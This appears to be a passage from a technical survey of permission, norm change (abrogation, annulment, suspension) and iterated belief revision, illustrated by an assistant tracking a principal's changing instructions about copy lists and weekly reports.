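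Giving an order and then lifting it can also change what an earlier order requires. In Yablo's example, the master orders the servant to work on the master's birthday, then orders him to work on Friday, and then permits him not to work on Friday. The servant now has to work on the birthday unless it falls on a Friday. This may be what the master wants if he means Friday to be free whatever happens. If he only wanted to take back the Friday order, he has accidentally made an exception to the birthday order.

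A more basic difficulty is that the rule depends on what counts as a reason. A servant who rests all Friday also fails to carry rocks that afternoon. He could have been idle in the afternoon and still obeyed the ban on doing no work, by working in the morning. If the idle afternoon counts as a reason by itself, it survives the subtraction, and the permission has no effect. Yablo's treatment of the case works because he takes "he didn't work on Friday" as a single reason. The rule therefore faces a version of Lewis's problem about how to divide the week into requirements, because it needs a way to divide the week into reasons.

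The same thing happens in Cornides's case if we count the facts that break each command as reasons. A child who watches television without doing the homework either plays or doesn't. Playing without doing the homework breaks the first command, but could also happen with the television off. Watching television without playing breaks the second, but could also happen after the homework. Both reasons are compatible with the ban that the permission lifts, so every way of using the permission remains forbidden. This is worse than leaving an unclear case open, because the new sphere should contain at least one world in which the child does what the parent has just permitted.

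*What difference might and may make* (2015) also argues that Yablo's subtraction fails, and offers a replacement based on part-whole relations between the facts that make propositions true. Others think the problem is the use of possible worlds. Rohrbaugh, in *An event-based semantics for deontic utterances*, builds the theory from states and events instead. *Permission and Possible Worlds* (2014) argues that no possible-worlds account of permission can be correct if permissions are to guide action.

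### Answers that do not enlarge the sphere

Gutiérrez-Rexach treats an act as a sequence of steps, and counts a way of performing it as permitted only if every step is permitted. Permission to go to San Francisco doesn't extend to burning the house, because some of the steps in burning it are forbidden. The same test excludes the wine cellar and the Saturday holiday. But before Thursday, taking Friday off was also a forbidden step. He takes the permitted steps as given, so his account doesn't explain how the master's words make this one permitted.

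*Expressing permission* (Starr 2016) has a similar gap. In Starr's system, a new permission combines with the existing requirements. If the servant must do A and the master permits B, the servant may do B only together with A. This works when nothing yet forbids a free Friday, because the permission leaves the ban on wine in place. But if the servant already has to work on Friday, the permission fails.

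Parsons makes this failure the starting point of his solution. On his view a permission never changes the sphere directly. It only fails if it is inconsistent with what the master has already said, as "You may do no work tomorrow" is in Lewis's example. The speakers then repair the conversation in two steps:

1. They go back to an earlier point at which the permission would have been consistent.
2. They add the permission again from there.

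If the master's only order about work was "Carry rocks every day", the speakers go back to the point before he gave it, which seems to free the servant on Saturday as well. Parsons accepts that the order is gone, but argues that the duty to work on Saturday comes back as an implicature, something a speaker conveys without saying it. A master who had changed his mind about the whole week would have said so. The servant can therefore infer that the master still wants work done on Saturday, and presumably also the wine left alone.

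This fits the way people talk, and it doesn't require anyone to divide the original order into parts. But Parsons says that there is no general method for finding the right point to return to, and that going back one step at a time can go wrong. Suppose two detectives agree that A's alibi is sound, then that B's is, and then conclude that A or B must be the murderer. If they then rejected only the alibi they accepted last, they would blame B merely because they discussed B second. Parsons also objects that people don't remember the earlier states of a conversation well enough to retrace them. An assistant with a complete log could retrace them, but would still have to infer which withdrawn duties the principal wants back. It could list those duties in its reply so that the principal can correct the inference before Saturday.

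## Removing a rule from now on, from the start, or for a time

Lewis's game looks only forward. A permission changes what the servant may do next, and nobody can change what it was right to do last week. In an office, withdrawing a rule can also affect what earlier events count as. Suppose the principal gives an assistant two rules in January:

1. Copy Dana on every contract.
2. Tell anyone copied on a contract about later changes to it.

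In March the principal withdraws the first rule. In April a client who signed in January changes the contract, and the assistant has to decide whether to tell Dana.

The second rule is still in force, so the answer depends on whether Dana still counts as copied on the January contract. In this example, people count as copied when a rule puts them on the contract's copy list. Lawyers distinguish several ways of taking a rule out of operation. Abrogation ends it from now on (*ex nunc*) and normally leaves its past effects in place. Annulment cancels it from the start (*ex tunc*), as if it had never applied. Suspension stops it from applying for a period, such as March.

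| Question | Abrogation | Annulment | Suspension for March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a contract signed in March go to Dana? | no | no | no |
| Does a contract signed in April go to Dana? | no | no | yes |
| Must the assistant tell Dana about the April change to the January contract? | yes | no | yes |
| If the assistant left Dana off another January contract, does that still count as a breach? | yes | no | yes |

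Annulment would change less if "copied" meant only that an email went out. The assistant did send Dana the January contract, and no decision about rules can change that. So the second rule would still apply, and Dana would hear about the April change under all three kinds of removal.

*Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision* (Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) describes an Italian case with the same structure. A 2008 law suspended criminal proceedings against the prime minister and three other office-holders during their terms. Under the penal code, suspending proceedings also suspends the limitation period, after which the state can no longer punish the crime. If a prime minister is accused of taking bribes at the start of 2006 and parliament abrogates the law in 2011, only two and a half years of the limitation period have passed, because it was suspended in July 2008. If the constitutional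 court annuls the law instead, the period was never suspended, so five years have passed and the charge is closer to expiring, even though the annulled law had protected the prime minister.

### Why revising conclusions or rules falls short

Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems* (2008), ask whether belief revision methods, such as AGM contraction, can produce these different results. They use defeasible logic, which, like prioritized default logic, has facts and ranked rules. A conclusion holds if an applicable rule supports it and stronger rules defeat any applicable rules against it.

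The first method they consider revises the set of conclusions and then builds a new theory from what is left. The conclusions alone don't show which rule produced them, so it is hard to tell which ones to remove. In the office, the conclusions include "Dana is on the copy list" and, once someone changes the contract, "tell Dana". Removing only the first would leave the second without support. Removing everything that follows from the first would wrongly remove "tell Dana" if Dana also had a right to the news as the project's manager.

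This method can also turn facts into legal rules. In Governatori and Rotolo's example, people with a high income pay the top tax rate, and Nino has a high income. If we remove "high income" from the conclusions and build a theory from the rest, we get a rule that imposes the top rate on everyone, whatever they earn.

Base revision changes the rules themselves, which is closer to what legislators do. Deleting rule 1 takes Dana off the list, and the assistant need not mention the April change. This result is right for annulment but wrong for abrogation, under which Dana should stay on the list.

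Another option is to keep rule 1 and add a defeater, a rule that can block a conclusion but never support one. Let d be a defeater against "Dana is on the copy list". It ranks above rule 1 but below any other rule that could put Dana on the list.

1. The client signs, so rule 1 supports putting Dana on the list.
2. The defeater d opposes this and outranks rule 1, so the conclusion fails.
3. Since d supports nothing, "Dana is not on the list" doesn't follow either.
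4. The condition of rule 2 is not met, so the assistant has no duty under it to tell Dana about changes.

Rule 1 is still in the rule base and would apply again if d were deleted. A defeater therefore works well for an exception or a suspension. Governatori and Rotolo object to using one for annulment because it removes only the rule's effects, whereas annulment in law removes the rule itself. If used for abrogation, a defeater blocks effects that should survive.

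Sometimes only some of a rule's effects should survive its removal. Suppose a 2006 rule classes people who earn less than 5,000 euros as needy, and another gives needy people a free council house. In 2007 the legislator retroactively abrogates the first rule, lowers the threshold to 3,000 euros and gives needy people medical aid. Jurists may argue that someone who earned 4,000 euros keeps the house but no longer counts as needy in 2007, because that status would also bring medical aid. Governatori and Rotolo can model this by replacing the status with a substitute that supports only the old benefits. The same problem could arise in Dana's case if the principal later allowed everyone on a copy list to veto changes.

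A reasoner can keep both the status and its consequences by deleting the rule and adding the surviving effects back as separate entries. Governatori and Rotolo accept that this repairs much of the problem, so their case against base revision rests mainly on retroactive change. A reasoner might handle a retroactive change by going back to the rule base as it was in January, removing the rule there, and redoing every later change. This produces two rule bases for January, one with the rule and one without it. The assistant needs the first to show that copying Dana was correct at the time, and the second to determine what Dana is owed now.

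### Two timelines

Governatori and Rotolo treat a legal system as a series of versions, each with its own timeline. One date identifies the version, and another identifies a point on its timeline. A retroactive change made in March alters how the March version treats January but leaves the January version as it was.

The second part of *Changing Legal Systems*, in which Governatori and Rotolo work out this temporal defeasible logic, attaches both dates to every rule. Let s mean that the client has signed the contract, c that Dana is on its copy list, m that someone changes it, and n that the assistant must tell Dana. For the January contract and the April change, the two rules are:

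(r₁ : s^Jan ⇒ c^(Jan, pers))^(Jan, pers)@(Jan, pers)

(r₂ : c^Apr, m^Apr ⇒ n^(Apr, pers))^(Jan, pers)@(Jan, pers)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r₁, r₂ | the names of the two rules |
| s^Jan | the client signed in January |
| ⇒ | what stands on the left normally supports what stands on the right |
| c^(Jan, pers) | Dana is on the list from January until something ends this; "pers" is short for "persistent" |
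| ^(Jan, pers) after the rule's closing bracket | the rule is in force from January onward |
| @(Jan, pers) | the rule entered the rule base in January and carries over into later versions |

Writing "tran", for "transient", in place of "pers" limits an item to a single point in time. The principal's decision in March adds one of three entries:

- Abrogation: (x : ⇒ (r₁ : ⊥)^(Mar, pers))@(Mar, pers)
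- Annulment: (x : ⇒ (r₁ : ∅)^(Jan, pers))@(Mar, pers)
- Suspension: (x : ⇒ (r₁ : ⊥)^(Mar, tran))@(Mar, pers)

Each entry is a meta-rule, a rule whose conclusion is itself a rule. Each has nothing to the left of ⇒, so it applies unconditionally. The symbol ⊥ stands for the void rule, which means that r₁ still exists but has no conclusion. ∅ stands for the empty rule, which means that r₁ does not exist at the times in question. Governatori and Rotolo define abrogation and annulment in this way. They don't define suspension, but their notation can express it if time is measured in months, because "tran" makes r₁ void only in March.

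Every query also has two dates. The expression +∂ Jan@Mar c means that c is provable for January in the March version. To check it, the reasoner takes the rules in the March version that are in force in January and tests whether their conditions hold.

- *Abrogation.* In the March version, r₁ is void from March but keeps its content for January. It puts Dana on the list in January, the entry persists until April, and r₂ requires the assistant to tell Dana.
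- *Annulment.* In the March version, r₁ has no content even for January. Dana was never on the list, so r₂ does not apply. In the January version c is still provable, which is the assistant's defence if anyone asks why Dana received the contract.
- *Suspension.* The January contract comes out as it does under abrogation. From April, r₁ has its content back and covers new contracts.

These results depend on c being persistent. *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues, 2005), which presents an earlier version of the framework, contrasts the duty to pay for damage in a car crash, which lasts until the driver pays, with the duty not to speak loudly in church, which lasts only while one is inside. If Dana's place on the list depended on r₁ renewing it every month, abrogation would end it in March and suspension would interrupt it. The principal's two sentences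 don't settle this, so whoever writes the formula has to choose between "pers" and "tran".

Annulment takes more work if the assistant already owes Dana something. Suppose the client had also changed the contract in February and the assistant hadn't yet told Dana. The duty to tell her came from r₂, which nobody has annulled. If the logic carries conclusions over from one version to the next, that duty remains in the March version even though Dana is no longer on the list. Governatori and Rotolo deal with this by tracing every conclusion that could depend on c, marking those that do as annulled, and adding a dated defeater against each. A duty with independent support, such as a rule about project managers, survives. To do this, the reasoner needs a record of which rules led to which conclusions.

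Real legislation may need more than two dates. Tamargo and colleagues cite the Italian budget law for 2018. Parliament enacted it on 23 December 2017, and it came into force on 1 January 2018, but one of its paragraphs applied only from 2019, and certain tax effects reached back to December 2017. Database designers separate when something holds from when someone recorded it, and *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) applies this distinction to systems that search legislation. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) gives some evidence that the extra dates matter. It compares Korean, US and German rules written as programs, and concludes that selecting the version in force on a given date is not enough in any of the three countries. In the Korean cases, transitional provisions decided a visible share of the outcomes.

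### Simpler methods and rules with an end date

Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, partly reversed the earlier verdict. He held that ideas from base revision can, under some restrictions, capture significant aspects of annulment, abrogation and derogation. This is plausible for a case as small as Dana's. The assistant could delete the first rule and add "Dana is on the copy list of the January contract" as a separate entry. It would also have to find every such effect, and it would need to keep the old rule base to explain its conduct in January.

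Tamargo and colleagues describe another approach, which adds time intervals to belief revision. When a new statement contradicts an old one for part of the old one's interval, the revision operator shortens that interval instead of deleting the old statement. For example, if a norm runs from 2001 to 2008 and a contrary norm takes over in 2006, the first norm then holds only from 2001 to 2005.

In Dana's case, this gives a result that isn't in the table. Suppose the assistant's rule is "if the client signs in January, Dana is on the list from January onward", and the principal now says that Dana is not on the list from March onward. The operator limits the rule's conclusion to January and February. Dana was properly on the list in those months, so leaving Dana off was a breach, but the assistant has no duty to Dana regarding the April change. A principal could well want this result, and might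 also call it "ending the rule from now on".

The rule about Dana had no end date. *Changes to Temporary Norms* (Cristani, Olivieri and Rotolo, 2017) extends temporal defeasible logic to rules that expire. In this logic, an authority can move the expiry date earlier or later, and in either case can keep or cancel the rule's effects in the gap between the old date and the new one, which gives four operators. Each operator creates a copy of the rule with the new end date and a second copy that covers only the gap, then abrogates or annuls the second copy.

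One of their examples shows why the gap needs separate treatment. A decree lets companies deduct a fixed amount from their monthly tax for three months if they declare in the first month that they need to. After two months, the government extends the decree by three months. Companies that made the declaration continue deducting, but others cannot start because the deadline for declarations has passed. If the principal had told the assistant to copy Dana until June and then extended this to July, it would be similarly unclear whether the extension covered contracts signed in July or only kept Dana informed about the older ones for another month.

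Cristani and colleagues prove that a rule with an expiry date is equivalent to an ordinary rule together with an abrogation scheduled for that date, so it doesn't need the new machinery. The translation takes time proportional to the size of the theory. They note that, as of 2017, nobody had studied whether the underlying framework is decidable, that is, whether some procedure always reaches an answer. In basic defeasible logic, which has no dates, conclusions can be computed quickly.

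### Validity and efficacy

Maranhão and colleagues describe these changes in terms of a rule's validity, which is its membership in a body of rules, and its efficacy, which is its capacity to produce effects during a given period. An abrogated rule is no longer valid but may still apply to events from before its abrogation. A suspended rule is still valid but has no effects, as when a government suspends parts of its rental or labour law during a pandemic.

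Governatori and Rotolo use "annulment" for removing a rule from the legal system and blocking all its effects, including past ones. Maranhão and colleagues instead reserve the word for efficacy, so that an annulment cancels the effects of a valid rule. When a court recognises a defect in the rule, the cancellation may run from the rule's enactment or only from the court's decision. If an assistant's specification just says "annulled", a reader who follows Maranhão and colleagues could conclude that the rule is still on the list and that Dana's rights over the January contract are intact.

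Maranhão and colleagues also criticise Governatori and Rotolo's approach for representing the removal of a rule by blocking its effects. They argue that a removed rule should no longer belong to the system. This criticism is fair for defeaters and the void rule, but has less force against the empty rule, which does record that r₁ is absent. Maranhão and colleagues conclude that AGM methods suit changes of validity and that Governatori and Rotolo's approach suits changes of efficacy. An assistant that serves one principal for years has to track both, because the principal will want to know which rules are current and what is still owed under the old ones.

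### "Forget that rule"

Principals rarely say "I abrogate". They say "you don't need to copy Dana any more", which suggests abrogation because it refers to the future, or "forget that rule", which could mean either abrogation or annulment. If the principal says "forget that rule" at the start of a busy month, it could even mean suspension.

For many rules, choosing between abrogation and annulment does not change what the assistant does next. If the principal withdraws "Never email clients after 6 pm", no obligation from earlier evenings remains in force, and the two differ only on whether a late email last week still counts as a breach. They lead to different actions only when other rules still use something the withdrawn rule produced, such as Dana's place on a copy list.

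The law has a default for unclear cases. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the version governing an event is generally the one that applied when the event occurred, with exceptions, for instance where a newer rule fills a gap or better protects people's rights. An assistant could adopt the same default and treat "forget that rule" as an abrogation. This would be risky if the principal withdrew the rule because it was a mistake, for example because Dana should never have seen the contracts. The assistant would then keep sending Dana confidential changes, which it couldn't take back. Before the first such message, it can ask, "Should Dana still hear about changes to the January contracts?"

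## A long series of changes and the postulates for repeated revision

Dana's case involved one rule and one withdrawal. Over several years a principal may issue, replace and withdraw hundreds of instructions, and a new one often conflicts with a combination of earlier ones. Suppose the principal gives an assistant three instructions about a weekly report, each in a separate message:

1. Write it in French.
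2. Use tables.
3. Don't do both.

The assistant has to obey the newest message, so it can keep only one of the other two instructions. The main theories of repeated change differ on which one.

### What AGM leaves open after the first change

AGM revision takes a closed set and one new statement and returns another closed set. The selection function that guides this choice belongs to the old set, and the theory doesn't provide one for the next revision. Delgrande and Jin (2012), in *Parallel Belief Revision*, repeat an earlier observation that only one interesting result about a second revision follows from the AGM postulates. If the second statement is consistent with the outcome of the first revision, accepting the two in turn is equivalent to accepting their conjunction. This covers "write it in French" followed by "use tables", but not a later "don't do both", which conflicts with the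 first two commands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to use one selection function for every closed set, which makes repeated revision possible but adds no requirements beyond those for a single change.

A ranking of possible outcomes fills part of the gap. The example has four outcomes: French with tables (FT), French without tables (F), tables without French (T) and neither (N). The assistant sorts them into levels from best to worst, with ties allowed, and must do whatever all the best outcomes have in common. When a new instruction arrives, the best outcomes that obey it become the new best outcomes. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proved in 1991 that a revision operator satisfies all the AGM postulates exactly when it works this way.

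A rule for changing the ranking itself is still missing, as it was for near-permissibility in Lewis's game. AGM determines which outcomes come first after a revision but not the order of the rest, and the assistant needs that order as soon as the next conflicting instruction arrives.

### The four Darwiche–Pearl postulates

Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argued that the AGM postulates are too weak to preserve conditional beliefs through a series of revisions, and proposed four more postulates. In the office example, a conditional belief would correspond to "if the report is not in French, it should still have tables". Let E be the assistant's state, including its ranking, let B(E) be everything E requires, and let E ∗ α be the state after instruction α. In each postulate, α comes first and β second.

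| Postulate | In terms of instructions |
|---|---|
| C1: if β ⊨ α, then B(E ∗ α ∗ β) = B(E ∗ β) | If the later instruction includes the earlier one, the result is the same as if the principal had given only the later one. |
| C2: if β ⊨ ¬α, then B(E ∗ α ∗ β) = B(E ∗ β) | If the later instruction contradicts the earlier one, the result is again the same as if the principal had given only the later one. |
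| C3: if α ∈ B(E ∗ β), then α ∈ B(E ∗ α ∗ β) | If β alone would have required α, then α is still required after the principal asks for α and then β. |
| C4: if ¬α ∉ B(E ∗ β), then ¬α ∉ B(E ∗ α ∗ β) | If β alone would not have ruled α out, then asking for α first does not cause β to rule it out. |

Each postulate corresponds to a condition on the ranking. Under C1, an instruction doesn't change the order among the outcomes that obey it, and under C2, it doesn't change the order among those that disobey it. Under C3 and C4, an outcome that obeys the instruction never falls in the ranking relative to one that disobeys it.

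C1 makes an earlier instruction redundant only for the moment. Suppose the principal says "write it in French" and then "write it in French with tables". The second message includes the first, so the current requirements are the same as if the principal had sent only the second. But the first message placed F above T and N, so if the principal later says "no tables", the assistant continues in French. If it had started with all four outcomes tied and received only the combined message, F and N would still be tied, and the choice of language would be open.

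The postulates must therefore apply to states, not just to sets of current requirements. Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann had shown that C2 contradicts a version of AGM in which the current requirements alone determine the response to the next instruction. The 1997 version avoids the contradiction by allowing two assistants with the same requirements to have different rankings.

### Three ways to update the ranking

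The postulates still leave room for many operators. Three of them differ in how far they raise the outcomes that obey a new instruction.

- *Natural revision*, due to Craig Boutilier, moves the best outcomes that obey the instruction to the top and changes nothing else.
- *Lexicographic revision*, due to Abhaya Nayak, places every outcome that obeys the instruction above every outcome that disobeys it, and keeps the old order within each group.
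- *Restrained revision*, which Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, introduced, does what natural revision does and also breaks ties in favour of outcomes that obey the instruction.

Here are the rankings for the weekly report, starting with all four outcomes tied. The sign > means "ranks above" and = means "ties with".

| Operator | After "French" | After "tables" | After "not both" |
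|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | FT = F > T = N | FT > F > T = N | F > FT > T = N |
| Lexicographic | FT = F > T = N | FT > T > F > N | T > F > N > FT |
| Restrained | FT = F > T = N | FT > F > T > N | F > FT > T > N |

The operators diverge at the second message. All three rank FT first because it is the best outcome with tables. Lexicographic revision also moves T above F, because T has tables and F does not. Natural and restrained revision keep F above T, the order set by "write it in French". "Not both" then rules out FT, so the assistant falls back on the next outcome. It uses tables without French under lexicographic revision, and French without tables under the other two.

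Starting from a flat ranking, lexicographic revision gives the same result as the recency rule, which goes through the messages from newest to oldest and keeps each one that is compatible with those already kept. Natural and restrained revision give absolute priority to the newest message but not to the second newest.

Natural and restrained revision differ if the third message is "not in French" instead of "not both". Under natural revision, T and N are still tied, so the tables are no longer required. Under the other two operators, T ranks above N and the assistant keeps the tables. Darwiche and Pearl criticized natural revision with a similar example about beliefs. We see a strange animal that appears to be a bird, then see that it is red, and then learn from an expert that it is not a bird. Natural revision makes us give up the belief that it is red. The philosopher Hans Rott remarked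 that natural revision treats the last input but one "with utter disrespect". Under natural revision, the assistant would have kept the tables if the principal had asked for them before asking for French. The order of two unrelated requests therefore matters in a way that no principal would expect.

Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, and Booth and Meyer independently proposed the same remedy, a postulate that Jin and Thielscher call Independence:

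If ¬α ∉ B(E ∗ β), then α ∈ B(E ∗ α ∗ β).

Independence requires that α be retained after revision by α and then by β, if revision by β alone would not have ruled α out. This postulate implies both C3 and C4 and excludes natural revision. Among the operators that satisfy C1, C2 and Independence, restrained revision changes the ranking least and lexicographic revision changes it most.

### No operator suits every series

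Lexicographic revision can be too strict in giving priority to newer instructions, though recency seems a sensible rule. Suppose the principal says "write the report in French", then "if it's in French, send it to Léa for checking", then "send nothing to Léa". If we treat the second message as a statement to make true, lexicographic revision keeps the two newest messages and drops the instruction to write in French. Under restrained revision, the report stays in French and isn't sent to Léa for checking, which is much more likely to be what the principal wants.

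In a case adapted from Booth and Meyer, we are in a wildlife park and see that a creature is red. A local person tells us that, since it is red, it must be a bird. It comes closer and is clearly not a bird. We should keep our observation that it is red and reject the local person's rule, as restrained revision does. But Booth and Meyer change the details so that the creature only seemed red from far away and the rule came from an expert on birds. Lexicographic revision now gives the better answer, although the three inputs have the same logical form.

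Restrained revision also preserves a starting belief through any number of inputs, as long as none of them contradicts it individually. In another of their examples, a teacher believes that one of the boys in a class won a competition and asks each boy in turn. Every boy says that either he or one of the girls won. Taken together, the answers suggest that a girl won, but under restrained revision the teacher concludes that the winner was the last boy asked. An instruction would survive in the same way if the principal undermined it bit by bit without ever contradicting it outright.

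Booth and Meyer conclude that an agent generally should not use the same operator for every revision. They suggest adding more structure to the agent's state to guide the choice of operator, but admit that the agent would then need a rule for revising the added structure.

Jin and Thielscher's *reinforcement revision* takes a more practical approach by attaching a number to each input. Every outcome has a rank k(w), with 0 for the best. After instruction α with strength m, the new ranks are:

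- k(w) − min k(α), if w obeys α, where min k(α) is the lowest old rank of any outcome that obeys α
- k(w) + m, if w disobeys α

Suppose "French" and "tables" both have strength 1. After the two messages, FT has rank 0, F and T have rank 1, and N has rank 2. "Not both" then leaves F and T tied, so the assistant has no basis for choosing between them. If French had strength 2, T would have rank 2 and the assistant would keep French. Strengths therefore let the assistant take emphasis into account, which dates alone don't allow. They also leave a true tie unresolved, which is a good reason to ask the principal. The drawback is that strengths add up when an instruction is repeated, even though a principal who mentions tables twice in a week may only have forgotten the first message.

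### "French and tables", then "not in French"

Most of the criticism of the four postulates concerns C2. Suppose the principal says "write it in French and use tables" in a single message, and later says "not in French". The second message contradicts the first, so by C2 the result must be the same as if the principal had never sent the first message, and the tables are no longer required.

If all outcomes start out tied, the first message produces the ranking FT > F = T = N. The other three outcomes all violate that message, so C2 keeps them tied. When "not in French" then eliminates FT and F, T and N are still tied, so all three operators no longer require tables. If the principal had sent "French" and "tables" as separate messages, lexicographic and restrained revision would have kept the requirement for tables.

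Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez raised this objection using the example of an electric circuit. We learn that its adder and multiplier both work, and then that the adder doesn't. We seem to have no reason to forget that the multiplier works. Delgrande and Jin give an extreme version in which an agent learns a trillion separate facts as one long conjunction, then learns that one of them is false and loses all the others.

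Defenders of C2 have three replies. Jin and Thielscher argue that a conjunction given as one input is one indivisible piece of information, and that anyone who regards its parts as independent should enter them separately. They also find it hard to see why someone would accept the ranking condition for C1 and reject the matching one for C2. If learning α gives no reason to reorder the outcomes where α is true, it also gives no reason to reorder those where α is false. Delgrande and Jin add that giving up the whole conjunction is sometimes right. If one person told us that both devices work and we then find that the adder is broken, we may stop trusting that person about the multiplier.

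The reply about a suspect source is weak when applied to instructions, because a principal who changes the language of a report hasn't become an unreliable source about tables. The reply about indivisible inputs is stronger, but it depends on how the message is divided. An assistant that receives "French, with tables, please" has to decide whether this is one instruction or two, as it did when it looked for maximal consistent subsets. Here the decision is easy to overlook because it has no effect until a later message arrives.

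Critics have proposed several repairs. Freund and Lehmann's framework implies a weaker postulate, C2′. It has the same conclusion as C2 but applies only if the agent rejected β before α arrived. In the report example the assistant had no earlier instruction about language, so C2′ doesn't require the assistant to drop the tables. It would apply if the principal had already been asking for French. C2′ also allows *amnesic revision*, which discards everything except the new input whenever there is a conflict. Jin and Thielscher prove that amnesic revision satisfies C1, C3 and C4, so C2 is the only one of the four that rules it out. Anyone who rejects C2 therefore needs another way to protect old instructions.

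Delgrande and Jin keep C2 for single statements but let an agent revise by a set of statements. Revising by {French, tables} gives the same current requirements as revising by {French and tables}, but a different ranking. One possible result for the set is FT > F = T > N, in which an outcome that satisfies one member still ranks above one that satisfies neither. A later "not in French" then leaves T ranked first. In general, if later input contradicts some members of the set, the others survive wherever this is consistent. This seems clearly preferable for a list of instructions, and an assistant could treat each separate request in a message as a member of the set unless the principal links them.

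C2 also conflicts with Rohit Parikh's principle that revision should leave unchanged any separate part of a theory that shares no vocabulary with the new statement. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis and colleagues, 2019) shows that this principle also rules out Independence combined with the rest of the theory. In the report example, "French" and "tables" share no vocabulary, so Parikh's principle requires the tables to survive the change of language, while C2 requires the assistant to act as though nobody had asked for them.

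### New orders and corrected orders

All of these operators come from a theory about evidence. Jin and Thielscher list two of its basic assumptions, that new information describes a world that isn't changing and that it is more reliable than what the agent believed before. So if new information contradicts an old belief, the agent concludes that the old belief was false. But a principal who asks for reports in French in March and in English in May need not have made a mistake in March, and the March reports were correct when the assistant wrote them.

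Logicians distinguish revising beliefs about a fixed situation from updating them because the situation has changed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you know that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If someone tells you that there is a book, you revise your beliefs and conclude that there is no magazine. If someone instead tells you that a book has since been put on the table, you update your beliefs, but you shouldn't conclude that there is no magazine, because it may have been there all along. Katsuno and Mendelzon suggested attaching a time to each statement, so that "French in March" and "English in May" don't contradict each other.

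A common update method changes each situation the agent considers possible only as much as the new information requires. If we apply this to what the principal wants, "French and tables" leaves FT as the only possibility. "Not in French" then changes only the language, so the result is T, which keeps the tables. C2 fails here, as it should if a new order replaces only part of an old one. *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023) examines the four postulates for repeated updates.

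The same method gives a different answer for the three original messages. After "French" and "tables", the only possibility is FT. "Not both" can change it to F or T, and the two changes are equally small. The assistant must therefore choose exactly one of French and tables, but the method doesn't determine which. This result is less decisive than those of the operators in the table, but it reflects the principal's words more accurately.

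Update has a serious weakness as a treatment of standing rules. Suppose the principal has said "send each report to exactly one of John and Mary", and now says "send this one to Mary". An assistant that uses update considers the possibility that John was the intended reader and adds Mary to it, which leaves open whether John should get the report too, as with the magazine on the table. But the first message was a rule about all reports and still applies, so only Mary should get this one.

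Revision handles this message correctly but can fail on the next one. Darwiche and Pearl discuss a murder that exactly one of John and Mary is thought to have committed. Persuasive evidence arrives against John and then against Mary. They think we should conclude that both were involved, and lexicographic revision gives that result. If the principal says "exactly one reader", then "send it to John", then "send it to Mary", the report goes to both under the same operator, but only to Mary under restrained revision. Two pieces of evidence can support each other's conclusions, but a second order about the same report often replaces the first.

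Some messages are corrections. "I wrote French, but I meant Finnish" shows that the assistant's record of the principal's wishes was wrong from the start, and the March reports may need rewriting. Such a message calls for revision and has effects like those of annulment, whereas "Finnish from now on" is closer to update and abrogation. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) deals with series that mix events that change the world with observations of it. Its method satisfies the Darwiche–Pearl postulates when the series contains only observations. An assistant would need to handle a similar mixture, but it would first have to classify each message as a change of mind or a correction, and short messages often don't make clear which they are.

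### How much of the past to keep

Operators for repeated change also differ in how much earlier information they keep. Amnesic revision keeps nothing from before a conflict. A ranking keeps the combined effect of earlier instructions but not the instructions themselves. If the principal asks for French on Monday and again on Tuesday, natural, lexicographic and restrained revision all leave the ranking as it was after Monday's message. If the principal then cancels Tuesday's message, the ranking doesn't show that Monday's still stands.

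Konieczny and Pino Pérez instead keep the whole sequence of inputs as the agent's state. Their operators with memory compare two outcomes by the newest input, then use older inputs to break ties. The simplest version gives the same answers as lexicographic revision, so an assistant can get those answers by storing a dated list of messages and computing the ranking when needed. In a later version, each input has its own ranking of outcomes. The ranking for "French and tables" could then order outcomes by how many of the two requests they meet, which violates C2 and keeps the tables. Jin and Thielscher object that the earlier operators rely on a fixed policy from outside the agent's beliefs, a criticism Rott had made of a related method by Lehmann. This may be an advantage for an assistant, since a principal can inspect a fixed policy.

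A complete history of inputs is useful only if the revision operator uses it. Lehmann also represents the agent's state as a sequence of inputs. But under one of his postulates, which strengthens C1, an earlier input has no effect on the result of any further series of changes if a later input includes it. An assistant that received "French" and then "French with tables" would have to respond to "no tables" exactly as if it had never received the separate request for French, even though that request is still in its log.

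Rankings are also hard to use in practice, because twenty yes-or-no questions about a report give more than a million outcomes to rank. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, survey belief change from the computer programs of the 1970s to current theory, and find that a large gap remains between theory and implementation. AGM revision is intractable in the worst case, and the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain the preferences it needs from users or data. They expect the early programs to contain useful ideas for building belief-change systems, because their designers had to work within tight limits on computation.

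### Kumiho, an agent memory with versions

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes Kumiho, a memory system that permanently keeps every version of an entry and marks the current one with a movable tag. If the memory contains "the client prefers warm tones" and the client now prefers cool tones, Kumiho creates a new version, links it to the old one as its replacement, and moves the tag. The old version no longer comes up in ordinary searches, but an agent can still request it. Other links record which conclusions depend on which entries, so the system can list earlier decisions that may need review.

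Park presents these operations as a form of belief revision on an explicit base, and claims seven postulates for them. Five are basic AGM postulates for revision:

- The new statement is accepted.
- Nothing is added beyond what follows from the old and new statements together.
- Nothing is lost if there is no conflict.
- The result is consistent if the new statement is.
- Logically equivalent inputs have the same effect.

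The other two, Relevance and Core-Retainment, come from Hansson's work on bases and prevent the loss of entries unrelated to the conflict. Park rejects Recovery because an agent can restore an old version directly. The proofs cover a deliberately simple logic whose basic statements link two items by a relation, as in "client – prefers – warm tones".

Park leaves as open questions the two supplementary AGM postulates for revision, which together with the basic postulates guarantee a ranking of outcomes. The seven postulates don't include the Darwiche–Pearl postulates either, so the claims concern single changes, even though the system stores a long series of them. If Kumiho held "French" and "tables" as separate entries, it could replace the first and keep the second. But "don't do both" doesn't specify which entry to replace, and the seven postulates would allow either choice.

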